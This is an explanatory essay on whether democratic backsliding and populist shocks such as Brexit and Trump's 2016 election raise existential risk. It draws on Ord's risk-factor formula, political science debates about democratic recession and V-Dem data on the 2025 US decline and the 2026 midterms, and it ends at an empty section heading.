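# Democratic backsliding and populist shocks as an existential risk factor

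## What are democratic backsliding, a populist shock and an existential risk factor?

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of a country's democratic institutions, usually by elected leaders. A populist shock is a sudden electoral upset in which a campaign against established elites wins, such as the 2016 British vote to leave the European Union or Donald Trump's election as US president the same year. An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of a permanent catastrophe for humanity without being such a catastrophe itself. Political scientists developed the idea of backsliding, while the idea of a risk factor comes from a much smaller group of philosophers and scientists who study threats to humanity's survival. After the 2016 votes, the question of whether this smaller group should have paid more attention to the health of democracies became more pressing.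 A populist shock need not weaken democracy, so an argument about populist shocks does not automatically apply to backsliding, or vice versa.

### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defining it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) date the academic discipline from Bostrom's paper, though they note that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell were already warning of nuclear extinction in the 1950s. Most people now use the definition given by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a general readership. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction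 of humanity's long-term potential.

That destruction could take the form of extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord described the last two in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books. In a collapse, civilisation falls and the environment is so ruined that people remain foragers forever. In a dystopia, a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole globe and nobody can ever escape it.

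Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why extinction alone is too narrow a test. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever, and most of the value of the future would be lost even though the species survived. Such a loss is existential mainly because it is permanent, but nobody can observe permanence at the time. Greaves imagines a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. An observer shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was, since the regime might still fall. But existential risk concerns what might happen, so anything that makes such a takeover less likely still lowers that risk.

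The fall of a democracy, or of twenty, is therefore not an existential catastrophe. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were not existential catastrophes either, because they ended. Ord's *The Precipice* explicitly sets aside even "new dark ages" if humanity could recover from them. So backsliding is relevant to existential risk only through its effect on the probability of something worse and irreversible.

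The critical essay *Democratising Risk* traces popular definitions of existential risk to a contested view of the good future, in which a technologically mature civilisation would have enormous value and failing to reach it would be the catastrophe. This dispute matters less here because, as Greaves points out, even people who doubt that extinction would be so terrible are likely to count a technologically enabled totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe.

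The people who study these outcomes form a small community. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord also worked and which closed in 2024, and Cambridge has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Much of the community's money and many of its recruits come from effective altruism (EA), a movement Ord helped to start, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruists compare problems, which they call "cause areas", to decide where money and careers should go. They usually judge them by scale, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Neglectedness counts against the defence of democracy because many people already work on it.

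### How a risk factor works

Researchers usually list existential risks individually, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Ord proposed a second way of dividing up the same total risk, based on a model from global health. Epidemiologists count deaths from cancer and heart disease separately, but they also ask how much ill health would be avoided if nobody smoked, since smoking is not itself a disease but contributes to many.

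To apply this to existential risk, let X be an existential catastrophe within some period, say the next century, and let f be the level of the factor. The factor's contribution to existential risk is

Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its lowest level).

Ord's own example is war between great powers. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord put total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six, or 16.7%, and guessed that it would fall by a tenth, to 15%, if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. On these figures, great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, or one in 60. Ord reckons this is more than all natural risks combined, and the two can be compared because both are in the same unit. Ord presents the inputs as personal guesses.

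A security factor, by contrast, lowers risk. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes that quotes the book at length, gives Ord's examples: strong institutions for avoiding existential risk, peace between great powers, and probably many ordinary social goods such as education and prosperity. Ord names global economic stagnation and "breakdown in the international order" among the conditions that raise risk. Healthy democracy could plausibly be a security factor too, which is the same hypothesis as backsliding being a risk factor.

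The formula has several consequences for that hypothesis.

- **It is causal.** The two probabilities have to differ because of the factor. If poor and unstable countries both lose their democracies and handle pandemics badly, the correlation does not show that one led to the other.
- **Contributions overlap.** Eliminating one factor changes what eliminating the next would achieve, so the contributions need not add up to the total. If backsliding raised existential risk mainly by making great-power war more likely, its share would already sit inside Ord's one in 60, and adding the two would count the same risk twice.
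- **Long chains shrink fast.** Ord is wary of "double catastrophes". Two independent events with a chance of one in a hundred each will both happen only once in ten thousand. A factor matters most when it is common, or when it acts on the largest risks. Ord suggests, for example, that the strain of climate change on governments might raise the risk from AI or engineered pandemics by about a tenth.

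Democratic backsliding is already happening in many countries, but how much it changes the chance of a later catastrophe is uncertain. Its mechanism also closely resembles that of the climate example, where Ord is concerned less about the heat than about the drain on a limited capacity to solve problems and cooperate across borders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the same idea in their definition, under which a risk factor may either make a catastrophe more likely or reduce humanity's ability to respond to one.

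The formula also measures only how much the probability would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its lowest. The effect of further decline is the probability at a worse level minus the probability now, and this difference can be much larger or smaller than the first. A modest loss of judicial independence in several middling countries might add almost nothing to the probability, while the loss of democracy in a nuclear power with leading technology companies might add a good deal.

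Two worries about the concept of an existential risk factor apply to democracy. Ord warned that once people may count indirect effects, almost any good cause becomes a contribution to human survival, and those who care about existential risk may drift into generic work that many others are already doing. Wiblin and colleagues argued that the concept invites motivated reasoning, since people can use it to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Ord agreed, but also worried that without the concept the field would stay insular and dismiss someone working on US–China relations as an outsider.

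### How democracies slide

Political scientists had often used the word "backsliding" without analysing it before *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016). Nancy Bermeo, a political scientist at Oxford and Princeton, defined it as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. This definition is broad enough to include a military coup. Much later work focuses on gradual backsliding, which the political scientist Milan Svolik called "the subversion of democracy by democratically elected incumbents".

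Bermeo distinguished six varieties and found that since the Cold War three have become rarer while three others persist or spread.

| Now rarer | Persisting or growing |
|---|---|
| Open-ended coup: soldiers or other state elites oust the government and set no end to their rule | Promissory coup: the plotters claim to defend democracy and promise an early vote |
| Executive coup: an elected leader suspends the constitution in one stroke | Executive aggrandizement: an elected leader weakens the checks on the executive one by one, by legal means |
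| Election-day fraud: stuffed ballot boxes and false counts | Strategic election manipulation: the incumbent tilts the contest long before polling day |

Promissory coups rose from 35% of successful coups before 1990 to 85% afterwards, but the promises were mostly empty. Of the twelve that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012, only Lesotho's was followed by a substantial improvement in political and civil rights, according to Bermeo.

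Executive aggrandizement, unlike a coup, leaves the head of government in office. The leader makes changes slowly, by popular vote or lawful decree, so that they appear to have a democratic mandate. Bermeo's main case is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party won the 2002 election and then larger shares of the vote in 2007 and 2011. A 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the body that disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then sent Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions.

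Strategic election manipulation often accompanies aggrandizement. Incumbents may keep rivals off the ballot, pack the electoral commission, hamper voter registration, spend public money on their own campaigns or restrict their opponents' access to the media. They take these steps early and rarely break the law in an obvious way, so observers who arrive for polling day find little evidence of manipulation.

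Bermeo presents much of the case for these governments. Turkey's old military and civilian elites had poor democratic credentials. Correa's programmes brought unprecedented falls in poverty and inequality, and three elected predecessors had been driven from office early, which makes a wish for a stronger presidency easier to understand. Established democracies also change their electoral and media laws often, so a hostile purpose is hard to prove. This ambiguity helps make aggrandizement effective, because it is harder to mobilize people against a new rule on judicial appointments than against a single event such as a coup. Leaders of different ideologies have used the method, and Bermeo's other examples include Abdoulaye Wade in Senegal and Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine.

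Political scientists often describe how far a country has moved using a ladder of four regime types. The best-known source for it is V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that scores countries mainly from expert surveys. In a liberal democracy, elections are free and fair, and courts, legislatures and civil liberties constrain the government. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker constraints. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. This category includes much of what scholars call competitive authoritarianism, where the opposition can still occasionally win. A closed autocracy has no real multiparty competition for national power. V-Dem uses "autocratization" for substantial movement down the ladder from any rung, although Grillo and colleagues, reviewing formal theories of backsliding, find that the word is most often used for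 regimes that are already autocratic.

Gradual backsliding tends to stop partway between democracy and dictatorship. Bermeo expected it to produce ambiguous, hybrid regimes more often than outright dictatorship, and found that the dictatorships that did follow failed democracies were shorter and less harsh than those of earlier decades. This is a reason for less alarm about existential risk, because a hybrid regime that voters can still remove is far from permanent.

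### Why a populist shock is different

The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". In *Global Challenges to Democracy*, Roberts, Bunce and colleagues draw two problems from this definition. The loser's dilemma is how to get the defeated side to accept the result, and the winner's dilemma is how to stop the victors from using office to make their advantage permanent. A populist shock does not by itself mean that either problem has gone unsolved, since democracy is meant to let an established side lose and its opponents take over. Backsliding is a failure to solve the winner's dilemma, so it depends on what the winners do next.

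Donald Trump's career illustrates the difference between a populist shock and democratic backsliding. His 2016 victory was a shock, and the losing candidate conceded. Roberts and colleagues report that specialists in comparative politics readily recognised his effort to overturn the result of the November 2020 election as an attempted self-coup, which is the executive coup on Bermeo's list. Trump and many supporters maintain that they were contesting a fraudulent election. Voters returned him to office in 2024. People's opinions of the 2016 result need not determine whether they consider it democratic or whether they condemn what happened four years later.

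The 2016 vote nonetheless made many Americans ask whether their own democracy could fail. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) calls that year's campaign a possible "immediate catalyst" for the question, but attributes the real pressure to structural changes in the economy and society and to geopolitical shifts. On that reading, a populist shock is better evidence of existing strain than a cause of decline.

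Brexit is even further from backsliding. It was a referendum, the Leave side won by roughly 52% to 48%, and the government carried out the result. Many Leave voters saw the outcome as a gain for democracy, because it returned lawmaking to a parliament that they elect and can dismiss. The case for calling Brexit a risk factor must therefore rest on other grounds. Governments may become less able to keep long-term commitments when a single vote can undo decades of policy. Allies may trust one another less. Ministers and officials who spend years on withdrawal have less time for pandemics or new technology, which reduces state capacity, the ability of a government to decide on policies and carry them out. A country could suffer all three losses with its elections, courts and press intact.

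### Three claims in one

To call democratic backsliding a neglected existential risk factor is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

Backsliding is an existential risk factor if it raises the probability of existential catastrophe. In Ord's terms, that probability must be higher at today's level of backsliding than at its lowest level, by enough to matter. The effect could be too small to qualify. Backsliding could also lower the risk, making it a security factor, if governments with fewer checks on them handled epidemics or dangerous technologies better. Populist shocks need a separate test because they are supposed to cause harm in different ways.

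A further claim is that existential-risk researchers gave the subject too little weight. This does not follow from the causal claim, because many political scientists, journalists, parties and foundations already work on democracy, and a small field might reasonably have left it to them even while believing that it mattered.

The final claim is that the researchers could have known better at the time. Showing that their judgement turned out wrong doesn't establish this, because a careful judgement can still be wrong. Bermeo's article appeared in January 2016, five months before the Brexit referendum. Anyone who read it then would have learned how elected leaders dismantle democracies, but also that the trends reflected "democracy's slow progress and not its demise".

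## What had political scientists warned of before 2016?

When Bermeo's article appeared in January 2016, political scientists had been arguing about the decline of democracy for almost twenty years. Much of the argument ran in *Foreign Affairs* and the *Journal of Democracy*, in essays that researchers from other fields could have followed easily.

### Elections without liberty

Fareed Zakaria, then managing editor of *Foreign Affairs*, gave an early warning in *The Rise of Illiberal Democracy* (1997). He distinguished democracy, a way of choosing a government, from constitutional liberalism, a set of limits on any government, such as the rule of law, the separation of powers, and freedom of speech and religion. Western readers tend to treat the two as one, but Zakaria argued that elected leaders in many countries were ignoring those limits. Argentina's Carlos Menem, for instance, had issued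 close to 300 presidential decrees in eight years, about three times as many as all earlier Argentine presidents combined.

Zakaria used ratings from Freedom House, a US organisation that scores countries every year on two seven-point scales, one for political rights and one for civil liberties. Among countries between dictatorship and settled democracy, half scored better on political rights than on civil liberties, up from 22% seven years earlier. This increase is weaker evidence of decline than it looks, because a country that introduced free elections and left its courts and press as they were would raise the share even though nobody there had lost any freedom.

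Zakaria placed the problem outside the West, in "the rest of the world". He presented the United States mainly as a model, because its unelected judges and unrepresentative Senate restrain majorities. He described Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic as successes.

### The democratic recession

The number of democracies was still growing when Zakaria wrote, but the growth stopped around 2006. The Center for International Private Enterprise reported in *What makes democracy work?* (2008) that freedom had just seen its first two-year net decline since 1994. Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford, called the change a "democratic recession" in "The Democratic Rollback", a 2008 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Its opening passage, which the think tank NDN reprinted in *A global recession for democracies?*, lists Nigeria, Russia, Thailand, Venezuela, Bangladesh and the Philippines as places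 where democracy had fallen or was slowly being stifled.

In *Stemming the democratic recession*, a shorter piece for Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, Diamond reported 23 reversals of democracy since 1974, 15 of them in the previous eight years. In Freedom House's ratings for 2007, 38 countries declined and only 10 improved. Diamond blamed high oil prices, which gave autocrats money to buy off opponents, and autocrats who had learned from the fall of neighbouring regimes. He considered bad government the most pervasive cause. Where police were abusive, judges corrupt and officials indifferent, citizens lost faith in democracy and became open to authoritarian populists such as Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez.

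In *Democracy Goes into Reverse* (2013), an extract adapted from his book *Democracy in Retreat* (2013) and published by The Globalist, Joshua Kurlantzick argued that the middle-class reformers who had once led the movement for democracy were often the ones abandoning it. He named regional powers such as Kenya, Thailand, Argentina, Hungary and Mexico as countries where democracy was declining, and predicted that this decline would be harder to stop than that of the 1920s and 1930s. The extract mentions the United States only as a country that had stopped promoting democracy abroad.

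Diamond (2015) gave a fuller count in *Facing Up to the Democratic Recession*, listing 25 breakdowns of democracy between 2000 and 2014. Elected rulers who abused their power caused thirteen, and military intervention caused eight. Nine of the thirteen were gradual, and the other four involved electoral fraud or a change to the election rules. Nearly one democracy in five had failed since the turn of the century.

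The rate at which democracies failed had also risen, though from an unusually low point, and it was still slightly below its 1974–83 level. By Diamond's figures, 16% of democracies failed in 1974–83, 8% in 1984–93, 11% in 1994–2003 and 14% in 2004–13.

Freedom House's yearly tally needs similar care because it doesn't measure how far each country moved. More countries declined than improved in every year from 2006 to 2013, but the world's average rating worsened only slightly, from 3.22 in 2005 to about 3.30, on a scale where 1 is most free and 7 least. Diamond called the recession "mild but protracted".

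### Was there a recession at all?

In the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of Toronto published a rebuttal, *The Myth of Democratic Recession* (2015). They compared four indices of democracy from 2000 to 2013 and found that the average score on each had stayed level or risen. From 2005 to 2013, only Freedom House's average had fallen, from 0.63 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 1999 and 2013, 23 countries had improved substantially on Freedom House's ratings and eight had declined substantially, and most of those eight had already been authoritarian.

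Levitsky and Way argued that many observers saw a democratic recession because they had misread the early 1990s. When the Soviet Union collapsed, dictatorships in Africa and the former Soviet bloc lost their foreign backers and ran out of money to pay soldiers and police. Many held competitive elections because they were too weak to prevent them, a condition that Way calls "pluralism by default". Outsiders mistook this weakness for democratisation, and Freedom House upgraded Turkmenistan to "Partly Free". When oil money and stronger states later let rulers tighten control, the same observers recorded a loss of democracy, although these countries had never really been democratic.

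Levitsky and Way then applied a stricter test to Diamond's list. They counted a country as a democracy only if at least one elected government had held free elections and handed power peacefully to an elected successor. This excluded 16 of the 25 breakdowns. Five of the countries in the remaining nine cases were still authoritarian in 2014, including one microstate.

The two articles agree on many of the facts and differ mostly over what to call them.

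| Country | Diamond | Levitsky and Way |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A democracy until 2000, then a breakdown | Competitive in the early 1990s because the state was in disarray |
| Turkey | Breakdown in 2014 | Never a democracy; moved from one hybrid regime to another |
| Venezuela | Breakdown in 2004 | A clear case of collapse |
| Hungary | Absent from the list of breakdowns | "At worst, a borderline case" |
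| Poland | Firmly consolidated and secure | A success, whose institutions had checked an autocratic-leaning president |

The stricter test will find few failures because it requires a handover of power, and new democracies, which are the likeliest to fail, often do so before their first one. It suits the question of whether established democracies were falling. Diamond's broader count is more useful for asking whether people were losing the chance to vote out their rulers, but it depends heavily on judgement. Nigeria, for example, is prominent in his 2008 essay but missing from his 2015 table.

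Levitsky and Way had the stronger case about the world average in 2013, since losses in some countries had roughly cancelled gains in others. But a level average is compatible with serious damage in particular countries, and Diamond was right that thirty years of expansion had ended. Levitsky and Way also did not promise that democracy was safe. They thought it had held up well against a financial crisis in the West and the growing power of China and Russia, and they wanted to understand why before a real authoritarian resurgence came.

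### Why rich democracies looked safe

Neither side spent much time on the possibility that a rich democracy might fail. There was a well-known statistical reason for this. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) classified every regime in 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990 as a democracy or a dictatorship to find out why rich countries are so often democratic. Growth might turn dictatorships into democracies, or democracies might appear at all levels of income, for many reasons, but survive only where people are well off.

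The evidence favoured the second answer. In countries with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 dollars adjusted for local prices, a democracy had a 12.5% chance of collapsing in any given year, which implies an expected life of eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the yearly chance fell to 5.7% and the expected life rose to about eighteen years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina's, where income per head was $6,055 in 1975. Above that income, 32 democracies had lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse, including 252 years that followed a fall in income.

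Przeworski and Limongi suggested why democracy is more likely to survive in rich countries. In their account, rival groups can either share national income through elections or fight for a dictatorship that takes all of it. In a rich country, the extra income is worth less to the winner because each group already lives well, and the economy takes longer to recover from the fighting. The groups therefore have less reason to give up on elections. Przeworski and Limongi admitted that this explanation was hard to prove rigorously.

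The finding also seemed to make the most frightening precedents irrelevant to rich democracies. Przeworski and Limongi guessed that income per head was only $1,474 in Germany in 1933 and $1,814 in Italy in 1922, far below the line. In the United States it was $18,095 in 1989, three times the line. Przeworski and Limongi called democracy "impregnable" in rich countries, a view that Roberts and colleagues later described as the conventional wisdom among scholars. Roberts and colleagues also report that Przeworski later calculated the odds of American democracy breaking down as 1 in 1.8 million country-years.

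The record supports much less confidence than that. If every rich democracy had the same yearly chance p of collapse, and the years were independent, the chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years would be (1 − p)^736, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 0.4%. At 0.4% a year, a single country would have about a one-in-three chance of losing its democracy within a century. The true figure is probably lower, since the danger falls steeply as income rises, but the count of cases is not enough to tell how much lower. Odds as small as one in 1.8 million country-years must come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the evidence.

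The study classified countries as either democracies or dictatorships, so a country in which courts lost their independence and the ruling party tilted elections would still count as a democracy until it became a dictatorship. The finding was therefore about democracies collapsing, and gave no direct evidence that rich democracies could not erode. Readers who took it to mean that little could go wrong in Washington or London were reading too much into it.

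### The survey evidence of 2016

The first prominent challenge to this confidence came in July 2016, a month after the Brexit vote and four months before the US election. In *The Democratic Disconnect*, Foa and Mounk (2016) used the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll, to argue that citizens of rich democracies were losing their attachment to democracy itself. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, which was also titled *The Danger of Deconsolidation*, they accused political scientists of assuming that wealthy, consolidated democracies never break down, and compared this to the failure to foresee the fall of the Soviet Union.

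Foa and Mounk (2017) argued that it was "untenable" to see falling trust in Western governments as a sign of higher expectations. Scholars who held this view thought citizens still wanted democracy but judged their politicians more harshly. Foa and Mounk cited their own findings from the year before. In 2011, a record 24% of young Americans said that democracy was a bad or very bad way to run the country. The share of Americans who approved of army rule had risen from 1 in 16 in 1995 to 1 in 6 in the latest survey.

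Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist known for work on changing values, replied in the same issue with *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (Inglehart, 2016). He accepted that faith in democracy had eroded over two decades, but argued that the data showed largely an American "period effect". A period effect changes the views of everyone who lives through certain years, whereas a cohort effect is a lasting difference in one generation. If younger generations were permanently cooler towards democracy, support would keep falling as they replaced their elders. If Americans were instead reacting to a badly functioning political system, support could recover once the system worked better, and other rich countries might avoid the decline.

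The figures leave room for doubt, since three-quarters of the young Americans did not call democracy bad and five in six Americans did not approve of army rule. Even people who gave the more worrying answers would not necessarily support a coup, or a leader who packs the courts. Foa and Mounk had found a warning sign, but nobody had yet tested how well it predicted backsliding. Their evidence also conflicted with Diamond's view, based chiefly on surveys from Africa and published eighteen months earlier, that public support for democracy had not significantly eroded.

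### What the warnings left out

By early 2016, researchers had described how modern democracies usually fail. Diamond's table already showed that elected rulers had done more damage to them than soldiers had. But almost nothing political scientists had published singled out the United States or Britain as a democracy likely to fail.

Diamond came closest, describing the loss of energy and self-confidence in Western democracy as "perhaps the most worrisome dimension" of the recession in the 2015 article. It cited Congress's failure to pass a budget, the 2013 government shutdown, the cost of campaigns, undisclosed political money and low turnout. These are mostly complaints about a government that cannot act, rather than about the unrestrained executive that backsliding involves. Diamond mainly feared harm abroad, where dictators would conclude that nobody would stop them. Zakaria had also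 turned to the West by 2003, when *The Future of Freedom*, a book-length version of the 1997 essay, carried the subtitle "Illiberal Democracy at Home and Abroad", according to The New Republic's review.

An older theory would have been a better guide. Roberts and colleagues recall a 1978 argument by the political scientist Juan Linz that a two-party system would end in self-destruction or civil war if its parties moved as far apart as possible and competed for the extremes. In 1990 Linz attributed the unusual stability of the American presidency to the moderation of its two parties. Together with Diamond's account of a polarised, deadlocked Washington, these two claims gave grounds for concern about the United States, although neither was specific enough to predict when trouble would come or how bad it would be.

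Political scientists gave even less thought to Britain. Zakaria cites England as a country whose strong local institutions had let it extend the vote smoothly. Brexit was not a case of backsliding, so this literature's failure to anticipate it is a different kind of miss. The closest thing to a forecast was Foa and Mounk's observation, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Democratic Disconnect*, that citizens had become less willing to stick with establishment parties, but it came too late to warn anyone about the referendum.

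Poland is the more embarrassing case for the specialists. In January 2015, Diamond disagreed with Levitsky and Way about whether there was a democratic recession, but both articles described Poland as a success. Roberts and colleagues now list it with Hungary among the former showcases that suffered significant erosion.

The debate was already relevant to existential risk because it covered nuclear-armed states. Diamond's 2008 list of democratic failures included Russia, which had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Diamond began the count of recent reversals with the 1999 coup in Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

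## How far has democracy declined, and can the measures be trusted?

When Diamond, Levitsky and Way argued over the global average level of democracy in 2015, it had hardly changed. It has since fallen on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). How far depends on how the average is calculated and how much one trusts the experts who supply the scores.

### From expert answers to a score

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that covers more than 600 attributes of democracy, with contributions from over 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Some attributes are facts, such as who has the legal right to vote. Others need judgement, such as whether a legislature would investigate a president who broke the law. Several experts on a country rate each of these separately, usually on a scale from 0 to 4.

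Experts may use V-Dem's rating scales differently, so one may give a 3 where another would give a 2. Instead of simply averaging their answers, V-Dem uses a statistical model that estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is. It can compare experts because some rate several countries or the same invented examples. The model treats each answer as an imprecise sign of a level that nobody can observe directly, and produces a best estimate of that level with a margin of error. This corrects well for one expert who is harsher than the others, but much less well for a bias that all of them share.

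V-Dem then builds two indices from 0 to 1. The electoral index, E, covers clean elections, suffrage, elected officials, and freedom of association and expression. The liberal index, L, covers the constraints that the legislature and the courts place on the executive, together with civil liberties and equality before the law. The LDI combines them:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × (E^1.585 × L)

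Half of the weight is on the product, so clean elections cannot make up for powerless courts, or the reverse. A country with perfect elections and no checks would score only 0.25.

V-Dem recalculates the whole series every year as more experts join, so past scores can shift slightly. Experts re-rate the quality of a country's elections only in years when it holds them, which matters a lot for the United States.

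### The world at the end of 2025

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The number of liberal democracies, the most democratic category, has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31. Autocracies are now home to 74% of the world's people, up from 50% in 2005.

V-Dem also lists 44 countries as autocratizing and 18 as democratizing. According to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* (2026), 28 of the 44 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. The ten newcomers to the list include the United States, Italy and the United Kingdom. The British declines that Nord and colleagues mention include reduced academic freedom and increased self-censorship in the media, so the UK's listing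 is not a judgment on Brexit.

The size of the global decline depends on what the average counts.

| LDI average | Peak | Fall from peak to 2025 | When the world was last at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | More than 50 years ago |

Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted figure because democracy is rule by the people, and they do not think gains in the Seychelles make up for losses in India. This choice is reasonable but makes the headline figure depend on a few very large countries. India has about 18% of the world's people, and its move from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy in V-Dem's classification between 2005 and 2025 accounts for most of the 24-point rise in the share of people living under autocracy. The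 Indian government rejects the classification, and its defenders can point out that Narendra Modi's party lost its outright majority in the 2024 election.

In the table, the country average is significantly below its peak only from 2020, so Levitsky and Way's view that democracy had plateaued still looks right for the period they studied. The averages weighted by population and GDP were already falling by 2016, but a careful observer could have missed this at the time, because V-Dem published its first annual report only in 2017 and non-specialists had little reason to weight countries by size.

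### The United States in 2025

The American LDI score fell 24%, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, and V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues report that this was the largest one-year fall in an American series that begins in 1789. Over Trump's first term, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.73. They estimate that a fall comparable to the American one since 2023, before the decline began, took about four years in Hungary, eight in Serbia and roughly ten in India and Turkey.

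Most of the damage was to the checks on the president. The score for legislative constraints fell 29%, from 0.86 to 0.61, though Nord and colleagues call it a third. Congress's oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025 on a scale of 0 to 4. Judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression, which counts towards the electoral index, fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73.

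The experts don't give reasons for their ratings, so Nord and colleagues suggest likely ones. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and fired independent inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. The overall US score is now the same as in 1965, but a single number can't show that the problems are different. In 1965 the main problem was the exclusion of Black Americans from voting and other rights.

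Supporters of the administration argue that dismissing officials makes the government more answerable to voters, because under the unitary executive theory the Constitution gives the president control of the whole executive branch. A Republican Congress that lets a Republican president act may also agree with the policy. Nord and colleagues dismiss the theory as a "fringe" doctrine, which was a weak point in their account. By July 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, had struck down the job protections of the heads of independent agencies, a central aim of the theory's advocates. Party loyalty alone still poorly explains the fall in the score, because many earlier presidents had a Congress of their own party and no other year shows a drop of this size.

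Nord and colleagues also found that American elections had stayed "largely unaffected – for now". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 2025 score carried forward experts' ratings of the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. Reusing those ratings probably kept the overall score from falling further. The next real test is the 2026 midterms.

### Other measures of American democracy

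Freedom House now publishes a combined score out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company linked to *The Economist*, scores countries out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) compared both with V-Dem's scores.

| Index | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI | 0.75 | 0.57 | −24% |
| Freedom House | 84 | 81 | −4% |
| EIU | 7.85 | 7.65 | −3% |

All three measures fell, but V-Dem's fell proportionally at least six times as much as either of the others. This is partly because V-Dem's LDI gives heavy weight to checks on the executive, where the change occurred. Freedom House spreads its points over many questions about rights and liberties, and the EIU also counts political participation and political culture. Readers who think checks on the president matter most will find V-Dem's figure more informative, but those who care mostly about whether citizens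 can vote, speak and organise have reason to prefer the other two.

Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, uses the simpler method of asking colleagues to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the results of its July survey of 568 of them. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to a record low of 53 in April 2025, and had recovered to 60 by the July survey. That is about the same as the low point of Trump's first term, and close to recent ratings for Poland (63) and Mexico (60). Britain scored 83 and Canada 88.

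The experts disagree about what kind of system those numbers describe. In July, 55% said the country had free and fair elections but only moderate checks on power, while 41% said it had unfair elections and weak checks, which is close to competitive authoritarianism. In a joint survey, federal judges, elite lawyers and law professors rated the rule of law at its lowest level in at least a decade, according to UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026).

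### The November 2026 midterms

Before the 2026 midterms, the Trump administration sued state election officials and repeatedly warned election workers that they could face prosecution (Huseman 2026, *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*). Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, also report threats to send agents to the polls and seize voting machines. Administration officials presented such measures as a defence against fraud and illegal voting.

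In the United States, both parties redrew congressional districts mid-decade for their own advantage. Texas Republicans went first, and California Democrats responded. Only 4% of Bright Line Watch's experts thought that American district boundaries favoured neither party.

International observers were largely absent from the 2026 US midterms. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had observed 12 US federal elections since 2002, but its election-monitoring office, ODIHR (2026), announced in September that it had received no invitation this time. ODIHR considered this a breach of a commitment that all OSCE member states made in 1990. *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms* (Heilprin, 2026) reports the White House's reply that Americans can oversee their own elections.

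Tens of millions of people voted on Election Day, 3 November, without major disruption from the administration (Wang and Parks, 2026, *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference*). The president's party lost both chambers. CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated on 8 November that Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats and about 256 House seats, having taken more than 40 districts from Republicans and avoided major losses from redistricting. Trump called the result "a giant step back in history". Huseman reports that no major Republican figure, statewide or national, had disputed the results by the end of election night.

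The election was a clear pass on Przeworski's definition of democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. But it was a fairly easy test, and a close result might have gone differently. The margins were so wide that a challenge had little chance of changing who controlled Congress, and election officials still do not know whether their preparations deterred the intervention they feared.

### Would objective measures show the same decline?

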